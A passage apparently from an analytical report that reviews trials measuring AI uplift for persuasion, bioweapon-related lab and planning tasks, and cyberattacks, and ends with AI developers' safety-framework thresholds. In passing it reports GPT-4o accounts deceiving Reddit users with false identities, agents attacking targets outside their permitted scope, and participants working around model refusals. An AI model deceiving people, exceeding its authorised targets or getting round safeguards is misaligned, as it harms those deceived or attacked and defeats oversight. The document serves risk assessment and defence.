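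Simon also cites the $48 to $75 estimate as a sign that persuasion has become, at least in theory, "dirt cheap". His argument about attention is stronger without that estimate, because it uses the chatbot's effect in the survey without reducing it.

The research organisation Forethought accepts that the gap exists but is less sure that it will last. In a Forethought article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) puts AI's persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. This is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. The estimate also covers a much wider set of skills than changing an opinion in a chat, including building relationships and capturing attention.

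But Linch thinks that both experiments and real-world use may fail to bring out what the latest models can do. In that case, better methods could close part of the gap without any improvement in the models. Linch cites a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Accounts run by GPT-4o reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated written arguments, the same model had reached about the 78th.

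The two percentiles measure different things, so the comparison is loose. The Zurich accounts also used false identities, in one case that of a trauma counsellor, which most researchers would not allow. Still, the chatbot did well even though nobody paid the forum's users to engage. It did not have to win their attention first, because they had come looking for an argument. This supports Tadepalli and Simon's view of what the bottleneck is, but gives some reason to doubt that it applies everywhere.

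According to the cost study's conclusion, campaigns may yet find ways to expose people to chatbots on a large scale. A company with a popular chatbot already has a large audience, but covert persuasion had little effect when Velez and colleagues tried it on people who were using a chatbot for other things.

Chatbots could also become less persuasive than they are in today's experiments, even if campaigns find cheaper ways to start the conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, most people in the control group did not yet have strong opinions about whether chatbots lean left or right. That may change as politicians such as Donald Trump attack AI as "woke", and chatbots are less able to persuade people who come to see them as opponents.

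## Biology trials with paid novices

Unlike a campaign's audience, someone who wants to make a biological weapon already has a reason to talk to an AI, so the important question is how much the AI would help. Researchers have tested this by paying novices to do laboratory work or solve written problems, with and without AI. The results range from no measurable benefit to a roughly fourfold one, and much of the difference comes from the tasks the novices were given.

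### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures how much AI helps people do biology, ran its laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many may have known the subject despite having little laboratory experience.

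The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, which were among the best available at the time. Each participant worked alone in the supplied laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

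There were five tasks: a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and an exercise in measuring RNA. The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (cell culture) | 69% | 55% |
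| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, giving a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

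Both groups did so badly that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, according to Hong and colleagues. They therefore combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model is right.

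For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was below 1. The model uses results from the individual tasks, where the AI group mostly did better, so its estimate depends less on whether four or six people finished. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. But it uses far more of the data and makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 AI models unlikely for novices like these.

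The AI group also tended to get further before failing. A larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

A few participants accounted for much of the success. About 23 participants produced the virus, and nine of them (39%) also assembled the DNA, compared with 17% of all participants. The average result may therefore obscure how much AI helps the most able participants.

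### Attendance and determination

Pay kept most people coming. The average participant attended 37 of the 39 sessions, and 128 of the 153 met the attendance rule for the per-protocol analysis. For cell culture, leaving out the other 25 appears to change the answer:

| | AI and internet | Internet only | Difference | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.5 points | 0.059 |
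| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

The benefit is statistically significant at the 5% level only among regular attenders, but this doesn't show that AI helps only people who persist. In both rows, 11 more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. Excluding the irregular attenders removed two successes from each group, along with 11 failures from the AI group and ten from the internet group. Both success rates therefore rose, and the risk ratio changed only from 1.25 to 1.28.

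The P-values are also lower than a stricter analysis would give, because Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI improved success and did not adjust for testing several tasks. A test that also allowed for AI reducing success would roughly double both values, which would put the result for regular attenders right at the 5% threshold.

AI probably did help with cell culture, but neither row shows what a determined person would achieve. The full sample includes people who stopped coming, perhaps because they lost interest or found something else to do over the summer. Someone set on making a weapon would presumably not stop for those reasons. The regular attenders were paid to come, and attendance records don't show how hard they tried to work out why an experiment failed.

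Even the keenest participant also had to keep to the trial's rules against homework and outside help.

More persistence would not necessarily make AI matter more. Given another month, some of the internet group would probably have caught up on cell culture, so AI's main benefit would have been saving time. On a task where people without AI get stuck for good, persistence could widen the gap, because only the people with AI would have anything new to try. The trial ended after eight weeks for everyone, so it can't show which would happen.

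### What participants did with the AI

Hong and colleagues paid people to attend and work on the tasks, but let them decide how much to use the AI. The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day. Individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image.

Heavier use did not clearly predict success. In cell culture, it was associated with 1.39 times the odds of succeeding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple relationship between amount of use and outcome. This evidence is weak because participants chose their own level of use. Someone whose cells keep dying has more to ask about than someone whose cells are thriving, which could hide a benefit even if every answer helped.

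During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. This fits a common explanation of the result, that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing the work or watching someone else do it.

A later reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND found another cause (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The two organisations re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before starting any hands-on work.

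In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to finish the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 41% of them succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

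Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and they handle badly written questions better.

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished, or a third of the AI group. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Better AI advice might still have put the group well ahead of the internet group, where 18% finished. Nobody has yet shown this in a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

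### Larger effects on written tasks

In February 2026, the same month as the laboratory results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a much larger benefit from AI on computer-based problems. Novices with AI were right over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages, about 3.4, is a better comparison with the laboratory trial's 1.42.

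On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI averaged 0.277 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 for novices without it and 0.222 for expert virologists without it. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, which makes the AI-assisted novices' lead over the experts less striking.

Participants in this study could give up more easily than those in most trials with forced engagement. Those doing written tasks mostly earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. They recorded their best guess every half hour and could stop if they felt they had made no progress since the last guess. Scores in the internet group barely improved over time, so making people stay longer would probably not have closed the gap.

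AI made no detectable difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem. Participants averaged 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the relevant work, and they suspect that AI would otherwise have helped largely by finding it. If so, giving participants a resource can make uplift look smaller.

AI models working alone also often beat the novices using them. A more skilled user, or one who trusted the model's answers, might therefore get more out of the same model.

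The size of the benefit in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial was between those found in the laboratory and computer-based studies. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten participants, Anthropic hired them through contracting firms, and Deloitte graded the plans.

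Anthropic reported that participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. In groups this small, one or two unusually good planners can change the ratio considerably. The ratio also doesn't measure how much more likely a plan is to work. Deloitte's rubric covered separate steps, and a plan that gets most of them right can still contain one error that would ruin it.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning study for Amazon, published in July 2026. It had 527 participants and covered four kinds of weapon. A control group planned for one day with a search engine, and a treatment group for one day with the model. A crossover group used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.

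Comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans people wrote using only a search engine shows whether the model helps someone start from nothing, and comparing the crossover group's two versions shows whether it helps improve an existing plan. Nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement between versions could come from the extra time. Gupta and colleagues partly guarded against this by requiring a significant and sizeable gain in both comparisons before they called the uplift material.

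Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters in response, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria when retested. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains, even though graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans. A model can evidently produce expert-quality text without making a novice's plan measurably better than one based on ordinary searching.

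The graders could only estimate how likely each plan was to succeed, and their estimates may be wrong in either direction.

### Why written and physical results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing ratios when the starting success rates differ. On the computer-based problems, AI raised accuracy from 5% to about 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. In the laboratory, it raised success at cell culture from 55% to 68.5%, a ratio of 1.25. The gains were similar in percentage points, about 12 and 13.5, but the ratios make the first look much larger.

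A grader can give credit for a written plan that gets the important steps right and is vague about the rest, but at the bench someone has to carry out the vague steps too, and a single slip can waste several days. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* makes this criticism of developers' evaluations in general, and concludes that answering sceptics will probably require physical trials. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests how well models plan DNA experiments, acknowledges that it does not measure whether the models improve results at the bench.

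Laboratory work can also narrow the gap, because people without AI can see that an experiment has failed, look for the reason online and try again over several weeks. A written question gives them no such feedback, so those who lack the knowledge at the start are unlikely to gain it.

But the reanalysis of the DNA task complicates this account. Choosing the right pieces is done on a computer, and nearly half of the people in the AI group who requested materials got it wrong. In the computer-based study, a coding task about DNA fragments showed the largest benefit from AI, with average scores of 0.778 with it and 0.167 without. The tasks were different, but the people who did the coding task also had technical training, so they may have been better at telling the model what they needed and checking what it gave them.

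That would fit a suggestion in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices. They can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The Active Site trial did not detect this pattern, but it excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it had little chance of detecting it.

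### The direction of each design feature

Some conditions of the Active Site trial would make AI look more useful to an attacker than it is, and others would make it look less useful. The table gives the most likely direction of each effect.

| Feature of the trial | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied laboratory and materials | Overstates | An attacker has to obtain them, preferably unnoticed |
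| Set tasks, assessed separately | Overstates | Participants did not have to choose a project or join the steps together |
| Models without safety filters | Overstates | Public versions may block the same questions |
| 156 hours over eight weeks | Understates | An attacker can continue for months |
| Pay as a main motive | Understates | An attacker may try harder after a failure |
| No help from other people | Understates | A group can divide the work and recruit experience |
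| Mid-2025 models | Understates | Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held people back |

These directions are more certain for what a novice with AI could achieve than for uplift, the difference AI makes. Supplying a laboratory raises success in both groups. If AI would also have helped people acquire the equipment, supplying it hides part of AI's benefit. If hardly anyone could acquire it, with or without AI, the real uplift would be close to zero regardless of the laboratory results.

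The effect of teamwork is also unclear. An experienced colleague might make the model more useful by catching its mistakes, or might know enough that the team doesn't need it.

How much safety filters matter depends on which model an attacker can get. Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of Anthropic's latest model, was released in September 2026 with additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain biology tasks. Filters may not stop everyone. In the computer-based study, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. However, an AI model produced that figure by classifying what participants wrote, and it also detected AI refusals in the writing of 22% of participants when they had no AI, so I treat the 90% as a rough indication at best.

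Nobody can add these errors up, because no trial has measured most of them. One of the trial's senior authors, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks such trials could err in either direction (METR, 2026). The author thinks one important possibility is that they understate what models can do, because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models and outsiders may take months to build useful tools around a new one.

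### Later results in 2026

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Most later evidence comes from tests that are quicker to repeat and do not put novices in a laboratory.

In April 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview from a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote protocols for a virology task. Those using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. No one produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

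These results suggest that newer models are more useful to trained people on written tasks. The improvement is not steady, since Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, and a difference of one error may be chance. The results also don't show how the same biologists would do in a laboratory, where the novices of 2025 struggled.

By September, Anthropic was already treating several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make known biological or chemical weapons. Its assessments had moved on to whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up, which a trial with novices cannot show.

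*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) is a study without human participants by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. It tested whether AI agents could re-create specialised biology software from limited published information. Such tests avoid the problem of participants who use AI badly. They are informative about an attacker who hands the computer work to an agent, but they do not measure how much AI helps a person do laboratory work.

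In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The cell culture results partly support this, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But only about one in eight of that group produced the virus, which Active Site describes as simpler to make than influenza. Inexperience was still a substantial obstacle to succeeding within eight weeks.

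Automation could remove some of that obstacle. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in all three real experiments. The model's first scripts contained errors, which it corrected after receiving the error messages. Only 17% of the Active Site novices managed to assemble their DNA by hand. The comparison is loose because the novices also had to work out which materials and method to use.

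Automated laboratories still depend on people with practical skills. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Staff built and configured it, prepared and replenished its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved DNA and RNA but no cells or animals, and Turner notes that they do not show whether a novice could use such a system to do dangerous work.

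## Cyber evaluations with people and with autonomous agents

A computer attack needs no laboratory, so AI can do much more of the work than it can in biology. Early cyber evaluations resembled the biology trials, with a volunteer acting as the attacker and a chatbot giving advice. By 2026, AI agents could complete whole exercises alone. An agent is a model that runs commands on a computer and uses the results to select the next one. Evaluators who test agents don't have to keep volunteers working on the task, but they have to decide how many attempts an agent gets and how much computing it may use.

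### Meta's two-hour study

Before releasing its Llama 3 models in 2024, Meta tested whether the largest of them helped people hack. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person first spent an hour without an AI model on a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, and the researchers encouraged them to use Llama 3.

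In the second hour, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole challenge in either hour.

Because everyone worked without the model first, the comparison mixes several things:

second hour − first hour = effect of AI + effect of practice + difference in difficulty between the challenges

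Someone new to such an exercise would probably do better the second time even without help, so practice may account for much of the 22%. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and also mention problems that could have made the model look worse. Some sessions overlapped with participants' meetings. Some participants also let the model finish long answers that a person working alone would have cut off, because they wanted the observers to have the complete output.

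Researchers can separate AI help from practice by having half the participants start with the AI. Suppose AI adds 0.3 phases and practice adds 0.5. People who use the AI second do 0.8 phases better with it than without it, and people who use it first do 0.2 phases worse with it. The average of these two differences is 0.3, the effect of AI. This works only if practice helps equally in both orders, which may not be true if people learn techniques from the AI and use them in the unaided hour. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), a study of programmers, one group worked with the AI tool Copilot first and without it second.

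Changing the order would not have fixed the short sessions. If AI cuts a job from 65 minutes to 55, it turns a fail into a pass on a one-hour test, but it saves an attacker with three weeks only ten minutes. A one-hour test can also miss AI's help with problems that an attacker would meet only after several days.

### Eight hours with a chatbot

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. RAND randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants had eight hours to work through three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges leading to a complete attack.

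Hardly anyone finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. The estimates were generally not statistically significant. If novices made up half the sample, there would have been about 39 with AI and 39 without, and the standard error of the difference could be as large as 11 points.

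AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the help seemed to give people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If so, a trial with forced engagement could miss part of AI's effect, because its participants already have a reason to continue. Someone trying to hack at home may never reach the later steps without AI help on the early ones.

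Among those who solved a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either. If some slower people finished only because they had AI, the figures understate how much time it saved those who would have finished anyway.

Half of the people in the AI group had the model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups. Unlike the Active Site biology trial, this trial therefore measured the help people got from models with some safeguards in place.

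A small case study also suggests that AI can help people get started in hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) reports on one of its own researchers, a computer science student with about six years' experience in IT but none in hacking. Over almost a year, she learned to use an AI agent for security work, then tried five challenges from an Austrian competition and solved four. On one of them she made 19 attempts, compared with an average of about four among competitors who answered a survey, but each attempt took less time than theirs did on average. She said her main obstacle had been not knowing where to start. The study can't show whether she would have solved the challenges without AI, or how many people would persist as long as she did, since she was the only participant and was writing a thesis on the topic.

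### Professional testers with an agent

The participants in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) had much more experience and a more capable tool. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They paired people with similar experience, then randomly chose one person in each pair to have AI. Everyone received 1,000 yuan (about $150) for eight hours of work on an identical copy of a simulated company network.

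The only AI that the AI group could use was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a DeepSeek model. They chose how much to use it and for what. All 20 began by handing it the whole task. After that, some left it mostly alone and others supervised it closely, and the number of times they stepped in ranged from 8 to 182.

| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
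| Average score for weaknesses found | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score, 158, went to someone without it. The largest practical difference was that 65% of people with AI got past the publicly accessible part of the network, compared with 15% of those without, a risk ratio of 4.3. Going outside the permitted targets is a serious fault in a professional tester, but it would not count against an AI model used by a criminal, who has no permitted targets.

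The comparison with unaided testers may already be unrealistic. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used AI tools for this work in the previous year. The respondents were volunteers, nearly all in China, so the true share could be lower. But if most testers now use AI, the control group worked under an unusual restriction, and the result is better evidence of how much AI has added to unaided work than of how much a new model would add to the tools testers already have.

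Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together got further than either did alone. They have strong evidence that AI helped people but weak evidence that the agent needed a person, because they ran the agent alone only once. Even an agent that could reach the internal network half the time would have a 50% chance of failing in a single run.

Individual sessions show that a tester's persistence can affect the result. In one, the agent reported that it had run out of promising approaches. The tester told it to keep looking, and it eventually reached the internal network. Another tester stopped after a similar report. Both were paid for the same eight hours, so payment did not ensure that they tried equally hard.

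Participants who stepped in more often tended to score higher, as did those whose agents processed more tokens. Neither pattern shows cause and effect, because a successful attack gives a tester more to do, and more skilled testers may also supervise more. Two participants who each used about 500 million tokens scored 12 and 135.

People in competitions can choose whether to use AI, so the teams that use it may differ from the others in skill or commitment. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. It compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports a completion rate of 73.3% with AI and 46% without. Experienced teams did better with AI and less skilled ones did worse, the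 reverse of the pattern in RAND's trial. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the contest teams chose whether to use AI and RAND's participants used chatbots rather than agents.

### What evaluators set when no person is involved

RAND later gave the challenges from its human trial to agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code with two models available in April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

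Part of this improvement comes from newer models and part from letting the model act autonomously, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. For an attacker, though, only the combined effect matters. A few months earlier, people with technical experience had almost never completed the harder chains in eight hours with a chatbot. An attacker who can leave the work to an agent needs far less patience, so measuring how long paid volunteers persist becomes less informative.

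Evaluators instead have to choose a computing budget. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the AI Security Institute measures the longest tasks models can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time human experts need for them. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, with each model limited to 2.5 million tokens. Newer models have since exceeded its projections.

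The limit of 2.5 million tokens is small compared with what people use without a limit. The median participant in the study by Yu and colleagues used 469 million in eight hours, nearly 190 times as many. Much of that is probably text the agent reread at each step, and the two studies may count tokens differently, so the gap in useful work is likely to be smaller. Yu and colleagues put the cost of the AI at only about 5% of what they paid participants, or roughly $7.50 a person. A result obtained under a tight token limit may understate what an attacker could do by spending a few more dollars.

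Elicitation can matter as much as the budget. In its 2024 evaluation, Meta also ran Llama 3 without human help 85 times, and every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The prompts were simple, and Wan and colleagues noted that people who put more work into prompting or tools might succeed. By 2026, Sperisen and colleagues needed only plain instructions, because Claude Code already included tools that an evaluator might once have had to build. An attacker who installs Claude Code gets those tools too.

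### Repeated attempts

An agent can also try again at little cost. If it succeeds with probability s on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who runs it ten times will most likely see no successes, but an attacker who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one. A reported success rate is therefore a poor guide to risk unless we also know how many attempts an attacker could make.

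The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of success on the next. This is often false. For example, the agent might be able to break into only one target in ten, succeeding 20% of the time on those and never on the rest. Its average success rate across all targets is still 2%, but repeating the attack on one randomly chosen target can't raise the chance of success above 10%.

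Suppose instead that every target is equally vulnerable, but each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out. The chance of ever getting in is s ÷ (s + 0.1 − 0.1s), or about 17%, even if the attacker is willing to keep trying indefinitely.

| Maximum attempts on one target | Independent attempts | Only one target in ten is vulnerable | Defender notices one failure in ten |
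|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 17% |

An attacker can avoid both limits by moving to a new target after each failure. If the targets are unrelated, one attempt on each of 100 targets brings the chance of at least one success back to 87%. Repetition is therefore more useful to criminals who don't care whom they hit than to someone who wants to get into one particular organisation.

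Recent studies give reasons to doubt that attempts are independent of one another. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 12 of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal network got in through the same entry point. Two unaided testers got in by a route that no AI-assisted tester managed to use. Fixing the common entry point might have prevented most of the AI-assisted group's successes. Earlier attempts can also make later ones easier. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same system.

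Most of these exercises have no defender who responds to an attack, so evaluators can measure whether an agent eventually gets in, but not whether a defender would have stopped it first. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include a defender, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defender's skill.

Real defenders may be more likely to notice an agent than a careful human attacker. In November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. According to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, but can still succeed. Whether this attack was the first depends on the definition, since Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* credits the security company Sysdig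 with documenting a fully autonomous ransomware operation in July.

### Evidence from banned accounts and real attacks

AI developers can see some of what criminals choose to do when no researcher has assigned them a task. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Sixty-nine percent used AI to develop tools, usually malicious software, and 65% used it to make files or code harder to detect. Only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had broken into. Participants in the trials by RAND and by Yu and colleagues had to attempt a whole attack, which is not what most of the banned users chose to do with AI. The trials may miss benefits in preparation, such as producing more malicious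 software or doing so faster.

About 80% of the banned users had misused Claude Code, while RAND's human participants used chatbots. The tools in the study by Yu and colleagues were closer to what the banned users had used, but the participants were experienced testers working with permission.

Like the figures in OpenAI's reports on influence operations, these percentages cover only what one company detected on its own service. They are not enough to calculate what share of attackers use AI, because nobody knows how many attackers there are or how many use other models, including ones run on their own computers. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so people who asked one or two vague questions are probably under-represented.

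Trends are uncertain for the same reason. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. It could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching higher-risk accounts had grown about two and a half times as much as its chance of catching low-risk ones. That would be a large change, so some of the increase is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the data.

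Published case studies are even less representative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical. CyberScoop reports that they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and summarizes the report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. Such cases can show that some criminals now do things that once required a state's resources, but they can't be used to estimate how many criminals can do so.

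The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including investigations at companies that had been attacked and misuse of Google's Gemini models. Investigators can find attacks that used another company's AI, but only if someone notices the attack and the traces reveal that AI was involved. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Attacks that defenders stop early cause little harm, but leaving them out of the count would understate how much criminals are trying to do with AI.

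An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 gives a rare count of both targets and successes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, and confirms a handful of intrusions. According to Cisco's summary, the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. But people chose the targets and, according to Guru and colleagues, also directed the final removal of data. The handful out of 30 can't be compared directly with the success rate per attempt in a test, because investigators may have missed some intrusions and the count of organisations doesn't show how many times the agent tried each one.

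## How safety frameworks use results obtained at full engagement

Investigators usually find real attacks only after the developer has released the model, so AI companies rely on test results to decide on release. They compare these results with thresholds in their safety frameworks, published documents that commit them to particular tests and safeguards. Most of these thresholds concern what a model could do for someone making full use of it. Companies consider only later, if at all, how many people would use it that way.

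### The thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each risk. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI compares the model's help with that of tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

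The cyber thresholds don't depend on a particular kind of user. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

OpenAI is rewriting this framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But in September 2026 the company still used the 2025 threshold to classify its Astra model as Critical for cyber (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's newer safety practices as still in progress.

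Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the latest from May 2026. The policy has one threshold for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons and another, revised in the May version, for novel ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to filters, access controls and security measures at these thresholds regardless of what its competitors do. The other thresholds cover sabotage by AI models and automated AI research, but there are none for cyber attacks or persuasion.

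Google DeepMind's thresholds refer more directly to harm. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the biology or cyber threshold if the uplift it provides would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on what the model can do, how many people would attempt an attack, and how often they would succeed.

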